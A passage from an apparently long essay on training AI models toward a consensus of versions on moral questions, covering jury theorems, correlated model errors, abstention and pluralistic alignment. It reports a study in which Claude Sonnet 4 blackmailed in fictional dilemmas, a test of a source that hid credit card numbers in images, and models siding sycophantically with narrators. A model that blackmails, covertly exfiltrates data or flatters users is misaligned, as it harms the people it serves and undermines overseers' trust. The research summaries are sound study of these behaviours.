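After training, the model gave firmer verdicts that depended less on the order of the options. But when it was given one side's account of a conflict and then the other's, it still agreed with both narrators about 44 percent of the time. It also accepted more of the users' framing, and the change was in the same direction when a larger model judged the same replies.

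The drop on the fables is small, and matching a fable to its moral tests reading as well as moral judgement. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also trained each variant only once, so another seed might have given different figures. They rewarded good arguments rather than consistency itself, so the experiment doesn't show that training for consistency makes judgement worse. But it does show that stable verdicts are weak evidence of sound ones. Even four arbitrary examples in the prompt, which are unlikely to have taught the model much about ethics, cut the share of order-dependent verdicts to 4.3 percent.

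A consensus of versions could have the same weakness. If every version tends to side with the narrator, all ten may help the daughter with her lie and also tell her father that she was wrong to deceive him. The developer would see all the versions agree both times.

### From some dilemmas to others

Developers can collect the versions' votes on only a small sample of the requests people will send. The consensus is useful only if the trained model extends it to the rest. Experiments at Anthropic suggest that whether the model does this depends on what the training examples contain.

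Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas that tempted it to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone. It misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Training on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

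Training on examples so close to the test may improve the test result without improving the model's behaviour more generally. Kutasov and colleagues therefore created a different set, in which the assistant gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. This set was about one twenty-eighth the size of their largest set of temptations, yet it reduced misbehaviour just as much and led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's conduct. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave and why, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

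A bare consensus target resembles the least effective of these datasets, because both contain answers without reasons. Adding reasons is hard, since versions can agree on an answer for different reasons. One version might refuse the daughter's request because lying is wrong, and another because her father might find out. If he could never find out, only the first would be sure to refuse. A developer who wants the consensus to carry over to that case has to decide which reason to teach. Kutasov and colleagues did not face this problem, because Anthropic had already decided that blackmail was wrong and had written down its principles.

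A model's earlier training also affects how it generalizes from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model specification before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could still adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described. Versions built on different base models might likewise learn the same consensus answers and then disagree on a dilemma that their training did not cover.

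In the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that, in Anthropic's experience, alignment training often generalises poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer who trains a model towards a consensus should therefore measure agreement on kinds of dilemma left out of the training, because agreement on familiar ones could hide continued disagreement elsewhere.

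## When is the minority version right, and does consensus erase it?

Even if training spreads the consensus to every kind of dilemma, the consensus will be wrong on some of them. In those cases, an outvoted version may have had the right answer, or none of the versions may have.

### Two kinds of rarity

Few versions may make a particular judgement even when the request is a common one, such as help with an ageing parent. Suppose a daughter asks for help writing a message about her father's driving. Nine of ten versions write the message, and the tenth suggests that she ask his doctor to arrange a driving assessment. A vote discards the tenth version's suggestion.

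An input can also be rare, meaning that the training data contain few examples like it. Suppose a man's small religious community forbids paid work for forty days after a parent's death, and he asks whether he may start a new job in the fifth week. All ten versions might tell him that his late father would have wanted him to go, because most advice in their training data is similar. No version disagrees, and this agreement makes poor advice look well founded.

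Consensus training removes dissenting judgements by design. Its effect on rare inputs is unintended and depends on how well the versions learned those inputs and how well the student copies the versions.

### What a vote can add

The best argument for trusting a majority of versions is a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its premises. A question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and one voter's being right makes it no more or less likely that another is. Under these premises, the probability that a majority of an odd number of voters is right rises toward 1 as that number grows.

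When independent versions are each right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of eleven is right about 75 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98 percent. By the same result, Condorcet's jury theorem, adding versions makes the majority less accurate if each is right only 40 percent of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is then right about 25 percent of the time.

The size of the majority also affects how likely it is to be right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. The majority has a 93.8 percent chance of being right before anyone sees the votes, but only 84.5 percent after an eight-to-six split. If p is the probability that one adviser is right, each vote in the majority's lead multiplies the odds that the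 majority is right by p/(1 − p). The table uses this rule to give the percentage chance that the minority is right when ten independent versions split, assuming that both answers were equally likely to be correct at the start.

| Split | Each version right 70% of the time | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 16 | 31 | 69 |
| 7 to 3 | 3 | 16 | 84 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 96 |

If versions were right 60 percent of the time on requests like the daughter's, the three that refuse would have about a one in six chance of being right. At 40 percent, they would probably be right. Nobody has measured how often versions are right on moral questions.

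The versions' accuracy can also vary from one question to the next. Suppose they are right 70 percent of the time on three quarters of questions and 30 percent of the time on the rest, where something in the training data misleads them. Their average accuracy is still 60 percent, but a majority vote of eleven versions is right 71 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if they were 60 percent accurate on every question. Adding more versions can't raise the vote's accuracy above 75 percent, because a larger vote is wrong more often on the misleading questions.

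The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between the two main premises of Condorcet's jury theorem, that jurors vote independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Jurors may be right more often than not across all trials, but their votes are then correlated, because a lying witness who seems honest misleads many of them at once. If we consider only the trials with such a witness, the votes may be independent, but the jurors are no longer more likely to be right than wrong. Versions of a model have far more in common than jurors who hear the same witness, since they learn from nearly the same text and often from the same human raters.

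### Ten versions, two votes

There is a standard way to express how much correlation weakens a vote. If n versions make errors that correlate with each other at ρ, their average error rate varies as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent versions. At ρ = 0 the formula gives n, and at ρ = 1 it gives 1, because versions that always fail together are no better than one. Ten versions with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent votes. Adding more versions cannot raise the number above 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

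The effective number of votes does not tell us how accurate the majority is. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives that for a simple case. Each version has a hidden score, partly shared with the others and partly its own, and it errs when the score falls below a threshold. If e is the error rate of one version and r the correlation between the scores, the majority's error rate approaches

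Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√r)

as the number of versions grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With e = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the errors themselves correlate at about one third, and the limit is 0.36. So if versions are right 60 percent of the time, even an unlimited number of them would be right together only 64 percent of the time.

A correlation of one third is close to what researchers have measured for models that differ only in seed. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained two judges, models that pick the better of two replies, from the same Qwen model with different seeds. The judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between judges built on different models. Ten versions with that higher correlation count as 2.2 to 2.4 independent votes. The measurement comes from a single pair of judges that shared their pretraining,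 so it leaves out the variation between pretraining runs.

Other experiments polled different models, or one model many times. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product descriptions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected 2.5 million rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up.

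| Experiment | Voters | Correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges (five small open models, two prompts each) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 judges (GPT, Claude and Grok) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |

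In Kohli's experiment, nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent accuracy by majority vote. The real panel of nine models reached 72.0 percent, and its best member alone reached 71.8. Differences in question difficulty, which would make even unrelated judges fail together, explained only 7 to 14 percent of the gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas unanimity among nine independent judges would almost guarantee a right answer.

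Fortuna and Bertalanič show how answers drawn at random can still be so strongly correlated. On any one question, a model's estimates scatter independently around an average, but that average differs from the true answer, and every estimate shares that error. Combining thirty estimates therefore reduced the error by only 1.7 percent. Three rounds of debate between copies of the model reduced the spread of their estimates by 93 percent but left the shared error unchanged.

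Two versions can also share more errors than their error rates would suggest. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂, both versions are wrong on a share

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

of the cases. With error rates of 10 percent, that is 1 percent of cases if the errors are independent and 4.3 percent if they correlate at 0.37. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to explain why a more varied pair of models may not help much. They trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. For one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. For another type, that share rose slightly.

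A developer can get more independent votes by including models of different ability. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. But GPT, Claude and Grok voting without the others reached 93.3 percent. Independent votes help little if the voters are often wrong, so a developer should be wary of adding badly trained versions just for variety.

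Those figures come from a benchmark that mixes facts, mathematics and instructions. On 300 pairs of replies from a dataset about safety, which is closer to a question of values, the same three models matched the human label 71 percent of the time on average, and their errors correlated at 0.60. Their majority vote matched it 68 percent of the time, slightly less than the average model, though with so few pairs the difference could be chance.

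### Right answers that lose the vote

Models that get the same question wrong often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Part of the difference is probably because some wrong options are more tempting than others. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

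Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated twenty employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each employer had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would have been left out. This comparison overstates the harm, because only rejections caused by shared mistakes are a loss. Twenty perfect rankings would agree completely and leave out 75 percent of applicants.

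A test of legal knowledge appears to show that majority voting discards many correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent of them, the best single model on 90.5 percent, and at least one model on 98.4 percent. They conclude that the models collectively "know" the answer but that no unsupervised voting rule can recover it.

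The 98.4 percent is much weaker evidence than it looks. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 models choosing at random would be right 98.7 percent of the time. These models were not choosing at random, since those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, but a lone right answer could still be luck. By the published figures, the majority was wrong on 48 questions and at least one model was right on 43 of those, but nobody can tell how many of the 43 reflect knowledge of the law.

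The comparison with the best model also applies poorly to versions, because versions score about equally well by definition and a developer has no known best version to choose instead. The relevant comparison is with a model picked at random. The 15 models scored from 57.7 to 90.5 percent and averaged about 75, so the majority did about 10 points better than a random pick.

Competition mathematics gives a cleaner measure of how often right answers are outvoted, because a model is unlikely to guess a number correctly. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, collected 16 answers to each of 150 problems from each of three open models. The majority was right 78.4 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the 16 answers included a right one in 43 percent of cases (margin of error 32 to 56 percent). In the rest, the vote had no right answer to discard. Each set of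 16 came from a single model, and separately trained versions might include a right answer more often. Training with the majority-vote reward described earlier would have made outvoted right answers even rarer.

Eaton and colleagues construct an extreme case which shows that two ensembles can agree closely and both be wrong. Nearly every version in the population is useless, and one, drawn with a tiny probability, is always right. Two developers each draw a few versions and use labelled examples to find the best weighted combination. The best combination ignores useless predictions, so both developers end up with nearly the same uninformative answer to everything. Doubling the number of versions barely lowers the error, so Eaton and colleagues' bound on disagreement correctly implies that the two ensembles agree closely.

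If the accurate version turns up once in a thousand draws, a developer who draws ten versions has a 1 percent chance of getting it, and one who draws a thousand has a 63 percent chance. Once it has been drawn, the labelled examples show that it is accurate, so it receives all the weight and the error drops sharply. Without labelled examples, as with the father's driving, the developer can't tell which version is accurate. In a plain vote it would count as one version in a thousand, and drawing more versions would not help.

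### Inputs that are rare in training

*Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) shows how distillation can affect cases that a teacher learned badly. It compared image classifiers trained on a teacher's predictions, called students, with ones trained on the labels alone. Most of the students had the same design as the teacher. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. For the two middle rows, the researchers had removed most of the examples of some classes.

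| Data | All cases | Hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | +0.4 | −2.6 (ten worst classes) |
| CIFAR-100, uneven | +2.2 | −1.5 (worst class) |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | +1.9 | +4.4 (worst class) |
| Personal income records | +3.1 | −5.9 (Asian men), −2.4 (Black women) |

The third row shows that rarity alone does not cause the harm, since a model can learn some classes from a few examples. The harm occurred on classes where the teacher was confidently wrong. The student copied the teacher's mistakes on those classes and generally became less accurate than the teacher. Lukasik and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the teacher less weight on classes where it was unreliable. Their method requires labels, and for the man in mourning a developer has no label that would reveal the teacher's error.

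The image experiments used a single network as the teacher, so they concern copying rather than consensus. The income experiment comes closer to distilling an ensemble of versions, because its teacher was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tested ensembles without distillation. They trained 1,000 networks on face photographs and chest X-rays, and combined them in groups of ten that differed only in seed. In judging whether a person was over 40, an ensemble was 2.2 points more accurate than its average member, but the gap between men and women in how often the classifier gave the favourable answer also grew by 2.2 points. Several other gaps between groups grew by less, some did not change significantly, and a few shrank.

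Averaging removes only the errors on which models disagree, so a group gains more from the ensemble when the models disagree more about that group. This was often the group on which the individual models already performed better. An earlier study by Ko and others (2023) had concluded that ensembles help every group, but it mostly compared easy classes with hard ones, while Schweighofer and colleagues compared people by age, sex and race. They also found that setting a separate decision threshold for each group made the predictions fairer and kept the gain in accuracy.

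Neither set of experiments used language models or moral questions. If the same pattern holds there, consensus most helps users whose requests the versions handled differently. Averaging doesn't help someone whose situation all versions misread in the same way, and the student may give that person slightly worse advice than any of its teachers would.

### A thousand split decisions

An invented case helps compare what consensus gains with what it loses. Ten equally good versions answer 1,000 questions and split nine to one on each. The nine are right on 930 questions, the dissenter is right on 50, and neither side is right on the other 20. Each version dissents on 100 questions and is right on 5 of those.

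A model that learns the consensus perfectly gives 930 right answers. A version picked at random gives

0.9 × 930 + 0.1 × 50 = 842.

Consensus therefore yields 88 more correct answers. The random version gives 5 of the 50 correct minority answers, but it also departs from a correct majority on 93 other questions. The remaining 45 correct minority answers belong to versions that the developer did not release, so consensus training removes very few correct minority answers for someone who uses only the released model.

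The larger loss is the chance to learn from versions that disagree. Together, the ten versions contain 980 right answers, 50 more than the consensus. Someone could find those 50 only by comparing the versions and looking through 1,000 dissents, of which one in twenty is right. A developer who distils an ensemble has already produced all those answers and can keep them, but with an agreement penalty, the different answers may never develop.

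The conclusion depends on how often the majority is right, so the table varies that rate while keeping the nine-to-one split. The last column shows how many times worse missing a correct dissent must be than losing a correct majority answer for a developer to do better by always following the dissenter.

| Majority right | Dissenter right | Consensus | Random version | Right dissents it voices | Cost ratio at which to follow the dissenter |
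|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 930 | 50 | 930 | 842 | 5 | 18.6 |
| 600 | 380 | 600 | 578 | 38 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 580 | 400 | 418 | 58 | 0.7 |

Some errors do more harm than others, which can be a reason to side with dissenters but not to pick a version at random. In the first row, if wrongly overruling a dissenter did 20 times as much harm as wrongly overruling the majority, consensus would be worse than picking at random, but always following the dissenter would be better than either. Picking at random means following the majority with a probability of 90 percent and the dissenter with a probability of 10 percent on every question, so its expected harm always lies between those of the other two policies.

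A developer can do better than either policy by considering what the dissenting version recommends. Suppose that in the earlier case of the flatmate who has stopped eating, nine versions advise keeping her secret and one warns that her life is in danger. If such lone warnings are right one time in ten, heeding them all is worthwhile as long as a missed danger is more than nine times as bad as a needless alarm. Most people would put the ratio far higher. The same rule would work poorly for the daughter's request, because deceiving the father and leaving him on the road both do harm, and the main difficulty is deciding which is worse.

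### What could make a moral answer right?

All these calculations assume that some answers are right. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, say the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems is that an objectively correct alternative exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the theorems can also apply to values, desires and preferences if these can be correct or incorrect, and that this is more controversial than it is for beliefs.

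Some disagreements between versions are about facts, such as whether the father would give up driving after an honest talk. That question has an answer even if nobody knows it in advance, and one version can be right about it while nine are wrong. The theorem can apply to the factual part of the disagreement without any assumption about ethics.

For the rest, one view is that moral questions have correct answers regardless of what anyone thinks. One version could then be right when all the others are wrong, but nobody could count the 930 and the 50, so a developer would not know which row of the table applied.

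Another option is to measure moral answers against human opinion. Kohli did something similar for language, counting an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. By this standard, a dissenting version is right when its answer matches public opinion and the other versions' answers don't, which a survey can test. The drawback is that a moral reformer counts as wrong until opinion changes. A third standard, agreement with the developer's written principles, has the same drawback, since it can't be used to find mistakes in those principles.

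Someone who thinks neither answer to the daughter is correct has no reason to worry that consensus erases the correct one. For that person, the earlier arguments about fairness and predictability are the ones that matter.

Mill's classic argument for protecting dissent, in *On Liberty* (1859), assumes that opinions can be true or false. He wrote that silencing an opinion means "robbing the human race". If the opinion is right, people lose the chance to correct an error, and if it is wrong, they lose the clearer understanding that comes from seeing truth collide with error. He also thought that people trust the majority around them too readily, since they are surrounded by that particular majority by accident. The same causes that made a man an Anglican in London, he wrote, would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. A version that relies on the agreement of other versions from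 the same pretraining run is in much the same position.

Mill's main example is Socrates, whom an Athenian court condemned to death for impiety and for corrupting the young. Mill believed that the court had honestly found him guilty. Condorcet, whose theorem favours majorities, attacked slavery in print in 1781 and argued for women's political rights in 1790, decades before most of his countrymen agreed. In 1867 Mill proposed in the House of Commons that women should vote on the same terms as men. He lost by 196 votes to 73, but few people today would side with that majority.

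One objection is that these cases are famous because the dissenters turned out to be right. Far more dissenters were wrong and have been forgotten, and Mill conceded that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging a matter that is not self-evident. A calculation by Sasahara and colleagues supports the objection. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will dissent about 61 percent of the time, and nearly all of those dissents are errors. A dissenting version may also have worse values than the rest, since a seed that makes one version kinder could as easily have made it crueller.

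Mill considered a related objection, that people must act on their best judgement even though it may be mistaken. He agreed, but he saw a difference between presuming an opinion true because it has survived every attempt to refute it and assuming it true to prevent anyone from refuting it. A developer who releases a model that gives the majority's answer is acting on a judgement, but one who also deletes the outvoted answers unread comes closer to what Mill opposed, because nobody can then find out whether the majority was wrong.

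The comparison has limits, because Mill was defending people, who hold their opinions for reasons and can go on arguing for them. Training towards a consensus does not silence anyone, and the daughter can still hear the case against lying from her friends. Socrates and Condorcet also reached their views by thinking, whereas a version of the model may differ from the others merely because its training examples came in a different order. Its minority view deserves attention if it comes with a sound argument.

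Moral reform may also depend less on outvoted versions than these examples suggest. If ten versions of a model trained on British books and newspapers from before 1867 were asked whether women should vote, all ten would probably say no, because most of that text took the existing law for granted. Ten versions can all permit a lie that only 55 percent of raters would permit for the same reason. Consensus training would then have no dissent to erase. But the arguments for women's suffrage were in print by then, and each version could probably set them out for a user who asked.

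## What can be done with disagreement besides training it away?

A model can present the case for an outvoted answer only if training hasn't removed its ability to do so. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned three models to always favour the same side in everyday decisions that divide cultures, such as whether to put personal goals or the group first. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to, and at recognising which answer expressed it. These two failures mostly occurred on the same questions. A little extra training in matching answers to viewpoints brought Llama's success rate back from near zero to over 90 percent, and the model largely kept its trained default.

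Consensus training would probably do less damage, because the majority of versions would favour different sides on different questions. But a developer who has paid for ten versions and collected their disagreements has reason to consider other uses for those disagreements.

### Answering only when the versions agree

One option is to answer when the versions agree and otherwise abstain or pass the case to a person. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, proposed such a rule for classifiers that make decisions about people, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. The developer trains many models on random resamples of the same data and calculates their self-consistency, the probability that two of them, picked at random, agree on a case. If B₁ of B models answer yes and B₀ answer no, the self-consistency is

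1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

The ensemble gives the majority answer if this number reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. With a threshold of 0.75, at least nine of ten versions would have to agree. An eight-to-two split gives 0.64, and the seven-to-three split on the daughter's message gives 0.53.

On an old dataset for predicting people's incomes, single models were wrong 17 percent of the time. An ensemble of 101 models was wrong on 8 percent of the cases it answered. On the cases it set aside because its models disagreed too much, the error rate was close to 40 percent, not much better than guessing. Finding those cases didn't require any correct answers. But on a dataset about reoffending, almost half the cases would have missed the agreement threshold, and on the income data the ensemble abstained more often for men than for women. When Cooper and colleagues replaced each of the 101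 models with a small ensemble, the system abstained less often, but the error rate on the income cases it answered rose to 14 percent.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested a similar rule on language-model agents that look up documents before answering. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, and each question required facts from several documents. The values in the table are percentages.

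| Model | Right in one run | Right by majority of three | Right when all three agree | Questions answered when all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

Requiring agreement raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, while voting added 0 to 2. Voting did little because a wrong early step often led an agent to the same wrong answer in every run. Requiring agreement can't catch those errors either. They occurred on 5.5 to 10 percent of the questions, depending on the model.

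The accuracy figures leave out the questions that the rule skips. Out of 100 questions, a single run of Claude gets about 81 right and 19 wrong. With the rule, it gets 54 right and 8 wrong. The rule therefore prevents 11 wrong answers but withholds 27 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about two and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. Disagreement between runs was still a useful warning of errors, and a better one than the confidence the models stated when asked, which was close to useless.

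These were repeated runs of one model on questions of fact. On value-laden inputs, abstaining has a further problem: it is rarely neutral. If the model declines to help the daughter because its versions split, she gets what the three refusing versions would have given her. A doctor can take over an unclear scan, but most chatbots have nobody to take over her question. Telling her that this is a close call and giving the main consideration on each side would be more useful. A single model distilled from the versions' average could recognise such cases from its own 70/30 leaning, if it had copied that leaning accurately.

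### Giving only answers that several models share

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method for handling dangers that can't be detected by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an image. The developer has k models, assumes that at least s are safe without knowing which, and sets a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round works as follows.

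1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the answer with the resulting probability.
4. If the answer fails, start again. After R failures, give no answer.

Suppose there are three models, two of them assumed safe, and they assign probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.01 to an answer. The two lowest probabilities average 0.105 and all three average 0.17, so the method accepts the answer with probability 0.105/0.17, or about 62 percent. If the third model had assigned the answer a probability of 0.25, the acceptance probability would be 90 percent. If only one model could have produced the answer, the acceptance probability would be zero.

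Kalai and colleagues prove that consensus sampling's chance of producing an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. This holds for every definition of "unsafe", so the developer doesn't have to choose one. They tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would have released a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never released one. The share of prompts that got no picture fell from 37 percent with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12 percent.

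Like a vote, this method makes rare answers rarer. Suppose seven of ten versions always write the daughter's message and three always refuse, and the developer assumes that six are safe. The six lowest probabilities for a refusal are all zero, so the method never produces one. If the developer assumes that eight are safe, refusals make up a sixth of the answers instead of three tenths. Kalai and colleagues accept that the method may discard an unusually good answer, because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. That is a good reason when one of the models may be sabotaged, but a weaker one when they differ only by seed and the question is whether a lie is justified.

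Consensus sampling also needs answers that several models are likely to produce word for word. That works for a yes or a no, but two safe models may have almost no long replies in common. A developer could use consensus sampling to make the decision and let one version write the reply. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that the method abstains too often and that colluding unsafe models can skew its output. The paper proposes a variant that returns one of the rejected answers after R failures. But if the models' likely answers barely overlap, nearly every answer the variant returns will be one the original test rejected.

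### Keeping the spread of views

A developer can also preserve disagreement, and the best-developed methods start with disagreement among people. Ordinary reward models obscure this disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one on replies scored from 1 to 5, combining three to five annotators' scores for each reply. When annotators agreed which of two replies was better, the model's scores for the two differed by 1.57 points on average. When some annotators strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other, the scores still differed by 1.34 points. A chatbot trained on such scores has almost as much incentive to take a side on divisive questions as on settled ones.

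*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small weighted set. The set is calibrated if, for any two replies, the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first equals the share of people who prefer it. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer a reply that helps the daughter with the lie. A single reward model that always prefers that reply is off by 30 percentage points, while a set of three equally weighted models, two of which prefer it, is off by about 3 points.

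The set can be small. Halpern and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/ε reward models are enough for an average squared error of ε, however many people the developer surveys. They train the models one at a time, each on the error that the earlier ones leave. On four datasets, two to four reward models matched the shares of preferences better than any single model that always picks a side could, and the gains tapered off at about six. Each additional reward model requires another round of fine-tuning, and the developer then has to train a separate chatbot for it.

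The developer can show users the replies of several chatbots, let users choose one, or pick one at random for each request. Random choice reproduces the spread of opinion across all users, but the daughter's answer depends on chance again. Halpern and colleagues also say that calibration may not suit highly contested issues, where a neutral answer is often safer. They prove that a developer can drop reward models with extreme preferences and lose little calibration. Dropping them would exclude a cruel view, but also an unusually good one.

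Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, give reason to doubt that the versions' own spread of answers could stand in for a survey. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum described earlier, with about 32 human judgements for each, and asked ten models for the same number of judgements. Where people largely agreed, the models did too. Where people were almost evenly divided, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from a pool of all ten models was off by about 30 percentage points, further than if each verdict had been decided by a coin toss. Even the best models tended to repeat one verdict.

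The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy, made up 82 percent of the values they mentioned, compared with 35 percent for people's ten most common. When Russo and colleagues prompted the models with values that people had cited on similar topics, the match with human judgements improved by 64 percent. These models came from different companies, and versions from a single developer would probably vary even less.

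### Finding a minority that knows more

Sometimes a few versions take account of something the rest have missed. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to look for such a minority without knowing the right answer. The method chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. In one example, people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what percentage of others would say yes. Most wrongly said yes and expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than its actual share, so the method chose "no".

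To see why this can work, suppose 90 percent of people would say Philadelphia is the capital if it were, and 60 percent would say so if it weren't. People who know these rates, but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, predict a share between the two. If the actual share is 60 percent, that is lower than they all predicted, so Philadelphia is not the capital. Over 490 questions, including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals and 14 percent for general knowledge.

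A developer could ask versions to predict each other in the same way. Suppose seven of ten write the daughter's message. Those seven predict that 95 percent of versions would write it, and the three that refuse predict 80 percent. The average prediction is

0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 80 = 90.5 percent.

Only 70 percent write the message, which is less than predicted, so refusing is the surprisingly popular choice. If the predictions had been 65 and 50 percent, their weighted average would have been 60.5 percent, and writing the message would have been the surprisingly popular choice.

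The three might refuse because they took into account a fact that most versions overlook, for example that the father's doctor can arrange a driving assessment. But the predictions would look the same if they only gave honesty more weight and correctly predicted that this was unusual. The rule favours a minority that correctly predicts it is a minority, whether or not it has better information. For a value-laden input, a surprisingly popular answer is therefore a reason to read the dissenters' arguments before deciding whether to adopt it.

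The surprisingly popular rule has done worse with language models than with people. In *Beyond Majority Voting: LLM Aggregation by Leveraging Higher-Order Information*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models that were right 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time on two-option questions. Majority voting was right 85.1 percent of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9 percent. Their explanation is that the rule corrects a systematic bias in human crowds that is weaker among capable models. Another likely reason is that they estimated the models' predictions of each other's answers from how often those answers coincided, instead of asking for the predictions, so models in the minority could not show that they expected to be outvoted.

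An inverted rule, which uses the predictions that would go with the opposite answers, was right 90.5 percent of the time in the simulation. The gain was smaller on real data, where accuracy rose from 72.2 to 73.3 percent on a dataset of preferences between pairs of replies. The rule probably wouldn't help with versions at all, because they are about equally accurate by definition, so there are no better ones for it to favour. Ai and colleagues prove that a majority vote is the best possible rule when models are equally accurate and make their errors independently, although versions' errors are not independent.

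Small groups are another obstacle. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) had only three models to mark each piece of work, too few for the original rule, so it used a substitute that picks the mark with the highest average predicted probability. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a related scoring method, which rewards answers that are more common than predicted. It notes that the incentive to answer honestly weakens when respondents give the same answer for different reasons. Versions that have different reasons for refusing the daughter's request would have this problem.

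### Settling the question openly

If versions often disagree on the same kind of request, the developer can decide what the model should do and write the decision down. The stress test of model specifications described earlier treated disagreement as a sign of gaps in the written rules. Versions are better for finding these gaps than the different products in that test, because the developer gave them all the same instructions and never intended them to differ.

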